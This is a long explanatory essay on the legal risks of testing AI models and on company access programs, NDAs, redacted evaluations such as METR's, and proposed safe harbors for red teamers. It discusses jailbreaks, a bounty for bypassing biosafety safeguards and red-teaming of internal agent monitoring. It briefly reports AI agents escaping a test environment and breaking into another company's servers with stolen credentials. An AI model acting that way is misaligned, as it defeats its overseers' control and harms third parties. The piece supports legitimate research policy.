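A company can bring a contract claim without owning anything, but only if the user agreed to the terms. US courts usually enforce terms that a user clicks to accept, but generally not terms that are only posted on a website. An intermediate case is a notice near a button telling users that continuing means they agree. Henderson and Lemley found that Claude required users to accept its terms when they created an account, while ChatGPT relied on a notice. The university team almost certainly has a contract because it has an API account.

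The terms may not bind other testers. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had breached its terms by scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages, because Bright Data could do so without logging in. A person who downloads an open-weight model that someone has reposted without its license could make a similar argument. The journalist who probes a shop's Claude-based chatbot could too, since she never made an agreement with Anthropic.

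A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. If the team publishes its 10,000 answers and a stranger trains a chatbot on them, the stranger has broken no promise to the developer, and the developer could bring a contract claim only against the team.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even a contract that the team clearly accepted may not be fully enforceable. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts," state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley mainly argue that some AI terms would give companies control over copying that copyright law denies them, and that courts should therefore refuse to enforce those terms.

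Copyright law could override a contract even when nobody has copyright in the material the contract covers. Congress left facts, ideas and methods unprotected so that people could use them freely, and a company that regained control of them through standard terms would defeat that purpose. Several courts have accepted this reasoning.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that limited the use of a telephone database. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision, and under it preemption would rarely help the university team.

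The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court ruled that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because it was really about control over copying.

Judge William Alsup, in California, reached a similar result on different grounds in 2024. X had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, a test known as conflict preemption. He concluded that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" for posts that belonged to its users. That system would have overridden fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and restricted information that Congress had left free.

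Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable to these arguments. The developer doesn't own the outputs and tells users that they own them, but forbids users to train competing models on them. The bans also restrict competition, so courts may refuse to enforce them under antitrust law or state rules against noncompete agreements. And developers who defend training on other people's work as fair use are in a weak position to object when someone trains on theirs. OpenAI's rule against distributing a classifier could face the same objections, since it controls what people do with outputs that OpenAI doesn't own.

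Whether courts will enforce clauses against reverse engineering is harder to predict. In 1988 the Fifth Circuit held that federal law overrode a Louisiana statute that allowed software companies to ban reverse engineering, but in 2003 the Federal Circuit enforced such a ban in a software license.

Responsible-use terms are more likely to hold up in court. Many courts let a contract claim proceed if it contains an extra element that makes it fundamentally different from a copyright claim. A rule against impersonating people protects privacy and a rule against writing malicious code protects public safety, so neither is mainly about copying. Judge Alsup accepted that state privacy laws fall outside the conflict he described. Some responsible-use terms could still fail. Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users who infringed copyright, which Henderson and Lemley consider close to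 the claims that courts rejected in the Genius and X cases. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained.

This distinction works against red teamers, because the rules that most often obstruct them, against requesting harmful content and bypassing safeguards, are the ones Henderson and Lemley consider more likely to hold up in court. Their argument is strongest against training bans, which affect only the university team's last step, building a classifier, so it helps a company that copies a model's abilities more than it helps a researcher who jailbreaks the model.

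The precedents for preemption are also fairly weak. The Genius decision was a summary order, which doesn't bind later panels of the same court, and Alsup's is a trial court ruling. Both cases concerned text that other people had written and anyone could read. An AI company could argue that its model produced each answer on request, for a customer who had agreed to the rules. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that courts may enforce some terms against people who accepted them, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

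### Proving a loss

To win substantial damages, a company that proves a breach must also show how much the breach cost it. The university team paid for its API use, so the developer earned money from the 10,000 prompts. The developer could claim for the staff time it spent investigating them, but that would probably be a modest sum. The larger loss would come from customers who left after reading the results.

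X tried to recover that kind of loss when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, in 2023. The center had scraped posts for research that criticized X for leaving hate speech and misinformation online. X argued that the scraping breached its terms, and it wanted compensation for the revenue it lost when advertisers stopped spending. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups told the court that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

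Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024 in his *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024), writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's alleged losses came from what advertisers did after the center published its findings, not from the scraping. Breyer also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss weak suits that target speech on public issues and normally requires the losing plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

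The ruling would help a researcher who had only embarrassed a company. How it would apply to Anthropic's consumer terms is less clear, because they specifically forbid conduct that exposes the company to "reputational harms". Contract damages cover losses that the parties could foresee, and Anthropic could argue that anyone who accepted this wording foresaw that kind of loss. The researcher could respond that the loss still came from publishing true findings.

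Liability caps offer the team little protection. The $100 cap in Anthropic's consumer terms limits only what Anthropic may owe a user.

The indemnity in those terms could be more expensive. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are less likely to find a contract preempted when it contains a promise to pay, as an indemnity does. This one covers legal fees from an "alleged breach", so if Anthropic sued the team, it might try to recover its own legal fees from them. The team would have a good reply, since many US courts assume that an indemnity covers only claims by outsiders unless it clearly says otherwise.

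### Unauthorized access

A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the most frightening of the three because violating the act can lead to prison as well as a civil suit. The act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. For years, some courts applied it to people who had permission to use a computer but used it in a forbidden way. On that reading, breaking a chatbot's usage policy could have been a federal crime.

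The leading case is now the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate for about $5,000 in what turned out to be an FBI operation. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not violated the Act, because his login entitled him to see that record and his reason for looking didn't matter. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it.

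The Court was partly concerned about terms of service. It warned that the government's broader reading could make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. A plaintiff needs "damage" or "loss" to sue under the Act, and the Court observed that the Act's definitions of both terms focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. A self-harm test normally doesn't cause that kind of harm.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether a closed gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. The law professor Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, says the footnote puzzled him, but he reads the decision as settling that breaking terms of service is not a crime. He thinks the best test is authentication, meaning whether someone got past a login or a similar check of identity.

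A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., had already reached a similar conclusion in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about research. Two computer scientists wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to post fake jobs and create fake job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they asked the court to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment.

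The court avoided the constitutional question by deciding that the plan wasn't a crime under the CFAA. Terms of service are long, change often and give people poor notice of what could send them to prison. Treating the terms as criminal law would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". That reasoning should protect researchers who invent users' ages to learn whether a chatbot treats teenagers differently. But the court added that breaking the terms might still have consequences in a civil suit.

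### Jailbreaks and access after a ban

OpenAI used the word "hack" loosely when it moved to dismiss the New York Times's copyright suit in February 2024. The newspaper had presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI alleged that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". It made the allegation to show that ordinary users would never see such output, not to bring a claim under the CFAA. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead. He didn't decide whether the Times had hacked anything, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss considers only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

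After *Van Buren*, a jailbreak looks more like misusing access than breaking in, because the tester has an account and sends text through the normal channel. Some legal scholars nevertheless argue that a model's refusal could count as a closed gate, so that a person who gets around it enters a forbidden part of the system. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the tester has stolen no password and has only found a question that the model will answer. The theory is weaker still for a downloaded model, because the developer has already given the user all of it.

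The answer could change if a test reached something other than the model's own responses. An AI agent may have access to email, files or other customers' records. A researcher who got it to open another customer's files would be much closer to the employee in the Supreme Court's example, who enters an off-limits folder. Tests of agents are therefore legally riskier than tests of chatbots, unless the researcher uses only accounts and data that she controls.

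Returning after a ban is riskier too. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The *Sandvig* court quoted that decision's rule that a person can violate the CFAA once permission "has been revoked explicitly", but did not decide how such a letter would affect access to pages that anyone can visit.

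LinkedIn told hiQ, a company that analyzed data from public LinkedIn profiles, to stop using that data. hiQ obtained a court order that prevented LinkedIn from blocking it while the case continued. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration after *Van Buren*. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the order again, finding that hiQ had probably not accessed a computer without authorization, because the profiles were open to everyone.

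A banned tester of a hosted model can't rely much on that ruling, because she needs an account to use the model and the Ninth Circuit treated a username and password as the typical barrier to access. When Reid Southen opened a new account after Midjourney banned him, his position was closer to Power Ventures's than to hiQ's. He could argue that Midjourney had closed one account without clearly forbidding him to open another, but a written warning would defeat that argument. A banned researcher probably takes a greater legal risk by opening a new account than she took by running the test that led to the ban.

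The hiQ case also shows that defeating a CFAA claim doesn't end a lawsuit. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the appeals court said companies in LinkedIn's position could still sue for breach of contract, among other things. LinkedIn made that claim, and later in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

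### The European right to study a program

The EU's Software Directive of 2009 lets testers who have the right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to work out the ideas behind it, provided they do so while running the program in ways they are entitled to. Any contract term that takes this right away is void.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule in 2012 in a dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming. World Programming had bought a learning edition of SAS's statistics software and studied how it behaved in order to write a competing product. The court ruled that SAS couldn't use its license to stop a lawful user from studying the program this way, even if the user's purpose went beyond what the license allowed.

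The right suits a researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own computer and wants to understand how it works. A study of why the model fails more often in Portuguese would fit the wording better than a plain count of failures. But the right belongs only to lawful users, so it wouldn't help the researcher in Berlin, who has no license from Meta for Llama 4. It also doesn't clearly allow anyone to alter a model by removing its safeguards.

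Weights may not count as a program, in which case the right to study programs may not cover them. Henderson and Lemley argue that users in the United States are freer when material has no protection, but in European law a lack of protection can leave users less free. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the rights EU database law guarantees to users don't apply to databases it doesn't protect, so the owner of such a database can restrict users by contract. A developer could make the same argument about unprotected weights.

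The directive probably doesn't apply to hosted models. It gives the right to someone who may use a copy of the program, and a ChatGPT user receives no copy of the model. Her browser loads some code from OpenAI, which she may study, but she would learn little from it about why the model answers as it does. A European court could read the directive more broadly now that so much software runs remotely. Even then, the right to test a program doesn't entitle anyone to an account.

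### Why doubtful terms still deter

A researcher who would probably win in court still has good reason to avoid a lawsuit. The disputes over preemption alone could take years and several appeals, and her university would have to pay its lawyers in the meantime. Henderson and Lemley expect that business users will often obey terms they could defeat, to avoid the expense. California's anti-SLAPP law reduces this problem when a company sues someone for criticizing it, but not every state has such a law, and the researcher recovers her fees only after she wins.

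Many people also follow contracts that a court wouldn't enforce. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by such agreements, and note that machine learning researchers tend to take developers' terms seriously. One researcher reportedly left Google because he believed it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs, although Google denied doing so.

Companies can take advantage of this without suing. Henderson and Lemley say they have themselves seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Some of these companies threatened researchers who had published unwelcome results, and accused them of distilling the companies' models. The article doesn't name the companies or the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the accusations were fair.

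Developers have their own reasons to avoid going to court. They trained their models on text from websites whose terms often forbid scraping, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly breaching its user agreement. If a developer sued a university and lost, its terms would also stop deterring everyone else. As long as nobody sues, no judge decides which clauses are valid, so cautious researchers have to assume that all of them might be.

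A company that hosts its model rarely needs to go to court to enforce its terms. It can close an account without proving a breach, a loss or a copyright, and the law gives the user few ways to get the account back. The court order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ was unusual, and it concerned pages anyone could read. If a developer cut off the university team halfway through its 10,000 prompts, the researchers would have to sue to regain access.

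## Access programs and confidentiality agreements for selected evaluators

Researchers can avoid much of this legal uncertainty by getting the company's permission before they start. The company then chooses who tests its model and often has them sign a separate agreement, which can allow tests that the public terms forbid. Some arrangements provide only a little free use of a public model, while others bring researchers into the company's offices for months. In return for deeper access, researchers usually give the company more say over what they publish.

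### Credits, red-team networks and bounties

A researcher access program gives academics free use of a company's API. In 2025 OpenAI's program offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expired after 12 months, and Anthropic ran a similar program for safety research. The company picks the recipients, but the researchers normally choose their own methods and publish without its review. The public restrictions still apply. If Anthropic gave the university team credits, they would cover the 10,000 prompts, but the team would still need separate authorization to bypass Claude's safeguards.

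A red-team network is a pool of experts a company can ask to test new models. OpenAI announced one in 2023, choosing members for their knowledge of fields such as biology, law and cybersecurity. It paid them for each project and decided who worked on which model. Members could publish their other research, but OpenAI warned that red-teaming projects often required nondisclosure agreements and might stay confidential indefinitely. A member who found that an unreleased model gave dangerous advice could tell OpenAI, but might never be free to tell the public whether the company fixed the problem.

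OpenAI's biology bounties have had an even broader confidentiality rule. In July 2025 the company invited vetted researchers to attack the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 to whoever first used a single jailbreak to get the model to answer all ten of the company's test questions on biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to accept a nondisclosure agreement covering all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

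OpenAI has a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak and the model's answers secret, because they could help someone make a weapon. But the agreement also covers the finding that a jailbreak exists and every failed attempt. If 50 people tried and three succeeded, none of them could publish that figure, so the public could learn it only from OpenAI. A narrower clause could keep the prompts and answers secret permanently but, once OpenAI had had time to fix the flaw, let participants report whether they had succeeded.

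### Verified users

Verification programs are for people whose work a model's safeguards would normally block, such as security analysts looking for flaws in a client's software. The AI company checks who they are or what they do and then relaxes some restrictions on their accounts. Anthropic has such programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI announced one for life science research in 2025 and started another, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Verified users of Trusted Access for Cyber still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and could presumably lose their verified status for breaking them.

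These programs help people who use a model for sensitive work more than people who test the model. A verified account has weaker safeguards than a public one, so it is a poor way to measure how well the public is protected. It is more useful for measuring what the underlying model can do. Fable 5's switches to a weaker model made that hard to measure.

### Testing before release

Companies give a few organizations access to models that the public can't yet use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's own results and add to its expertise. It recommends no fixed schedule, and its members use these assessments "where appropriate".

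METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known evaluators. Its *Updates* page lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. METR has also tested how well companies monitor their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks red teaming Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

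For one project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to publish.

Government testers also depend on companies' cooperation where no law requires testing. In a December 2026 answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. Both statements can be true, because a company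 can take part in some tests and decline others.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows in unusual detail how an access agreement works. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody can learn by prompting Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees at the company between August 12 and October 29. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data.

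The data Anthropic gave METR included measures of several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and didn't get to. But it learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

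Anthropic expanded METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

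For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny recounts that METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

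METR could still publish its main conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mostly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

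Readers can follow the argument from benchmarks, but they can't see why METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They also can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes METR's case stronger than the published version. He may be right, but METR cautioned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

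The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

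This difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the acceleration of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

METR's work had other limits besides redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

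### Who checks the redactions

An evaluator who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can judge whether the company was right to remove material. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR did not assess whether the company should have left out the non-public evidence it relied on. An outside review of a report therefore may not cover the report's omissions.

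Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for the unredacted acceleration report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that a good reason for withholding material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee responsible for scrutinizing AI.

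Byrne's request is a fair test of Anthropic's explanation. If the danger is that rivals will copy Anthropic's methods, providing a document confidentially is much less risky than publishing it. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, since a parliamentary committee has more members and staff than METR's small team and hasn't signed the same agreement.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

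An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who will speak frankly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't specify what the researchers had done.

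Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no more details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

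The accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive, but not necessarily over what happened. Korbak may have been assigned to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Even if he removed the details he considered sensitive, OpenAI may have considered others sensitive. Without seeing the policy and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

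The dismissals could still make evaluations less informative. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong have reason to tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. METR could negotiate for particular documents, but it would have trouble noticing what an employee chose to leave out of an interview.

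The dispute didn't stop METR from publishing its study of OpenAI's internal monitoring on October 22. But the study covered the system through July 21, and shows little about how freely OpenAI's staff have spoken to evaluators since October. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

### What evaluators trade for access

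The companies' case for confidentiality is strongest when a leak could help an attacker. Evaluators such as METR are obvious targets because they hold secrets from several leading developers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its infrastructure in May. The probing included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

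Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. Information that would speed up Anthropic's rivals is valuable to Anthropic, and publishing it could also lead to dangerous models sooner. The company therefore has both financial and safety reasons to redact it, and under its agreement with METR it doesn't have to show which it is acting on.

The main arrangements compare as follows. Most of the underlying contracts are private, so the table shows only the general pattern.

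| Arrangement | Who chooses | Access | Publication | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Company, from applications | Public models | Usually free, without review | Credits run out or expire |
| OpenAI's red-team network | OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased | Often barred by a nondisclosure agreement | Project ends |
| OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty | OpenAI, after vetting | Permission to attack ChatGPT agent's safeguards | Barred by a nondisclosure agreement | Bounty closes |
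| Verification programs | Company, after checks | Fewer restrictions | Ordinary terms seem to apply | Company withdraws approval |
| METR's acceleration assessment | Anthropic and METR agree | Internal data and interviews | METR's conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions | Assessment ends |
| UK government testing | Company decides whether to submit | Models before release | Depends on the agreement | Company skips the next test |

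Each kind of tester can find things the other can't. The university team could not have learned what was in Anthropic's private risk report. But another team could rerun the university team's 10,000 prompts and check the failure rate, while repeating METR's assessment would require the same access METR had. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

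Selection can also affect evaluators who take no money from the companies they evaluate. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from those companies. But they still provide it with access and tokens, and an evaluator that loses access can't do this kind of work, however much funding it has.

### Proposed minimum conditions

An evaluator bargaining alone has little power, because the company can hire a less demanding one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR, was set up partly to solve this problem. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. A common standard helps only if evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet it, and a company can still hire a firm that never adopted it.

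METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions and how much they mattered, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. This condition would place little burden on companies. OpenAI could add a similar right to its biology bounties, so that participants could at least say they had found something they weren't allowed to describe.

Anthropic has published its own conditions for evaluators, who should have expertise in assessing advanced models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture agreed in 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, even if that work is a small part of its revenue. A standard could require evaluators to disclose such ties in every report, as METR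 did with its employee's job offer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious approach that resembles financial auditing. Independent auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's assessment falls well short of the highest level because Anthropic could decline requests and dropped one planned check.

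Even with an audit, the public would have to take the conclusion on trust, because it wouldn't see all the evidence. It would also matter who chose and paid the auditor. One partial remedy is to give a second body the same confidential material, as Byrne has requested for his committee. Mowshowitz supports a stronger version, a subpoena from the US Congress requiring Anthropic to hand over the full report. Either would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator judge whether the redactions hid anything that changes the conclusion.

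## Safe harbors that companies can promise

With a safe harbor, a company promises in advance not to punish anyone whose testing meets stated conditions, whereas access programs help only the people a company selects. Many companies already make such promises to security researchers, and in March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to extend them to people who test how models behave.

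Researchers have proposed that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts because of their research. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account.

### The legal safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt. A company would promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy. It would also treat their tests as "authorized" under the CFAA. This authorization protects researchers more than the promise not to sue, because the CFAA punishes unauthorized access and a company can normally authorize access to its own computers.

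The company would also give up claims under Section 1201 of US copyright law. That section forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the company might otherwise argue that its model's safeguards are such locks.

In another commitment, the company waives any terms of use or usage policy that would prohibit the research, but "only for the limited purpose" of that research. The university team testing whether a chatbot gives self-harm instructions would need this waiver, because its prompts could otherwise breach the contract even if the company never sued. The company should put the waiver in the contract, since terms such as Anthropic's commercial terms may override a promise on a separate web page.

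Finally, if someone else sued a researcher, the company would "take steps to make known" that she had acted in good faith. A letter to the court might help her, but she would still have to pay her own lawyer.

### The technical safe harbor

The draft's commitments on accounts are more cautious. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, which leaves room for mistakes by automated systems. It would also promise to restore accounts it wrongly penalized, and not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

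The company still has to work out who is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest two methods, one of which is to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies vouch for people before they start. Each organization would get its own API keys and decide which researchers may use them. The company could trace any misuse to the organization, which would be responsible for it. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

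This method could reproduce the faults of company-run access programs if a company chose only a few friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, help assemble the partners, including universities abroad. Even then, a university held responsible for misuse might turn down riskier projects, and an artist such as Reid Southen may have no organization to vouch for him.

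The other method is to review suspensions after they happen. The researcher appeals, the company applies criteria it has published, and ideally outsiders check the decision. Anyone can appeal, but the decision may come too late to save a study. If the university team lost its account after 5,000 prompts and got it back a month later, the developer might have updated the model in the meantime, and the team couldn't combine its results from before and after the suspension.

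Some fears would remain under either method because no safe harbor could do much about them. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers who worry that testing a company's models will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

### What researchers promise in return

Researchers could test only the systems a company has put in scope. They would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. They couldn't disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. Anyone who came across other people's confidential data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

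These duties come from computer security, and most of them carry over easily to chatbots. The duty to report promptly is less clear. A security researcher usually finds a particular fault on a particular day, whereas the university team might see its first bad answer after 40 prompts and not know for another month whether the problem is common. The proposal doesn't specify whether the reporting period starts with the first bad answer or when the team learns that the problem is common.

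### The 2024 audit

None of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined in March 2024 had made both promises. In their table, only Cohere gets full credit for a legal safe harbor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get partial credit, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney get none, although the paper's text lists Google among companies with safe harbors for security research. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how they identified violations and acted on them.

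The audit is now mostly of historical interest because Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff that same month, and the other companies have since replaced the models in the table. In February 2025 Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers, though its brief isn't independent of the audit.

Two weaknesses that the audit found in existing promises matter more than the scores, because they can recur in any policy.

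### Who decides what counts as good faith

At the time of the audit, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith and following their policies. Such a promise protects a researcher only if the company approves of her conduct, which it judges after seeing her results. If those results embarrass the company, it has a reason to find fault with her methods. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this discretion.

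US courts often require a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly, and they may refuse to treat a promise as binding if the company can ignore it at will. Neither rule helps a researcher much beforehand, because she would have to go to court to learn whether she was protected.

Companies outside AI do this too. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reserves the "sole right" to decide whether someone broke its bug bounty rules accidentally or in good faith, but it tells researchers that contacting it beforehand will count in their favor.

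A company can also narrow the definition of good faith. IBM (2025) adds its own name to the US Justice Department's wording, requiring that research avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM may have meant damage to its computers, but a true report of a serious flaw can also harm a company.

Companies have some reason to want sole discretion over whether a safe harbor applies. Some people who report flaws demand money for their silence, and a company can't wait for a committee before it responds to extortion. But it doesn't need sole discretion for this, because a policy could explicitly exclude extortion and let someone else decide the less obvious cases.

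### Why security promises leave out harmful answers

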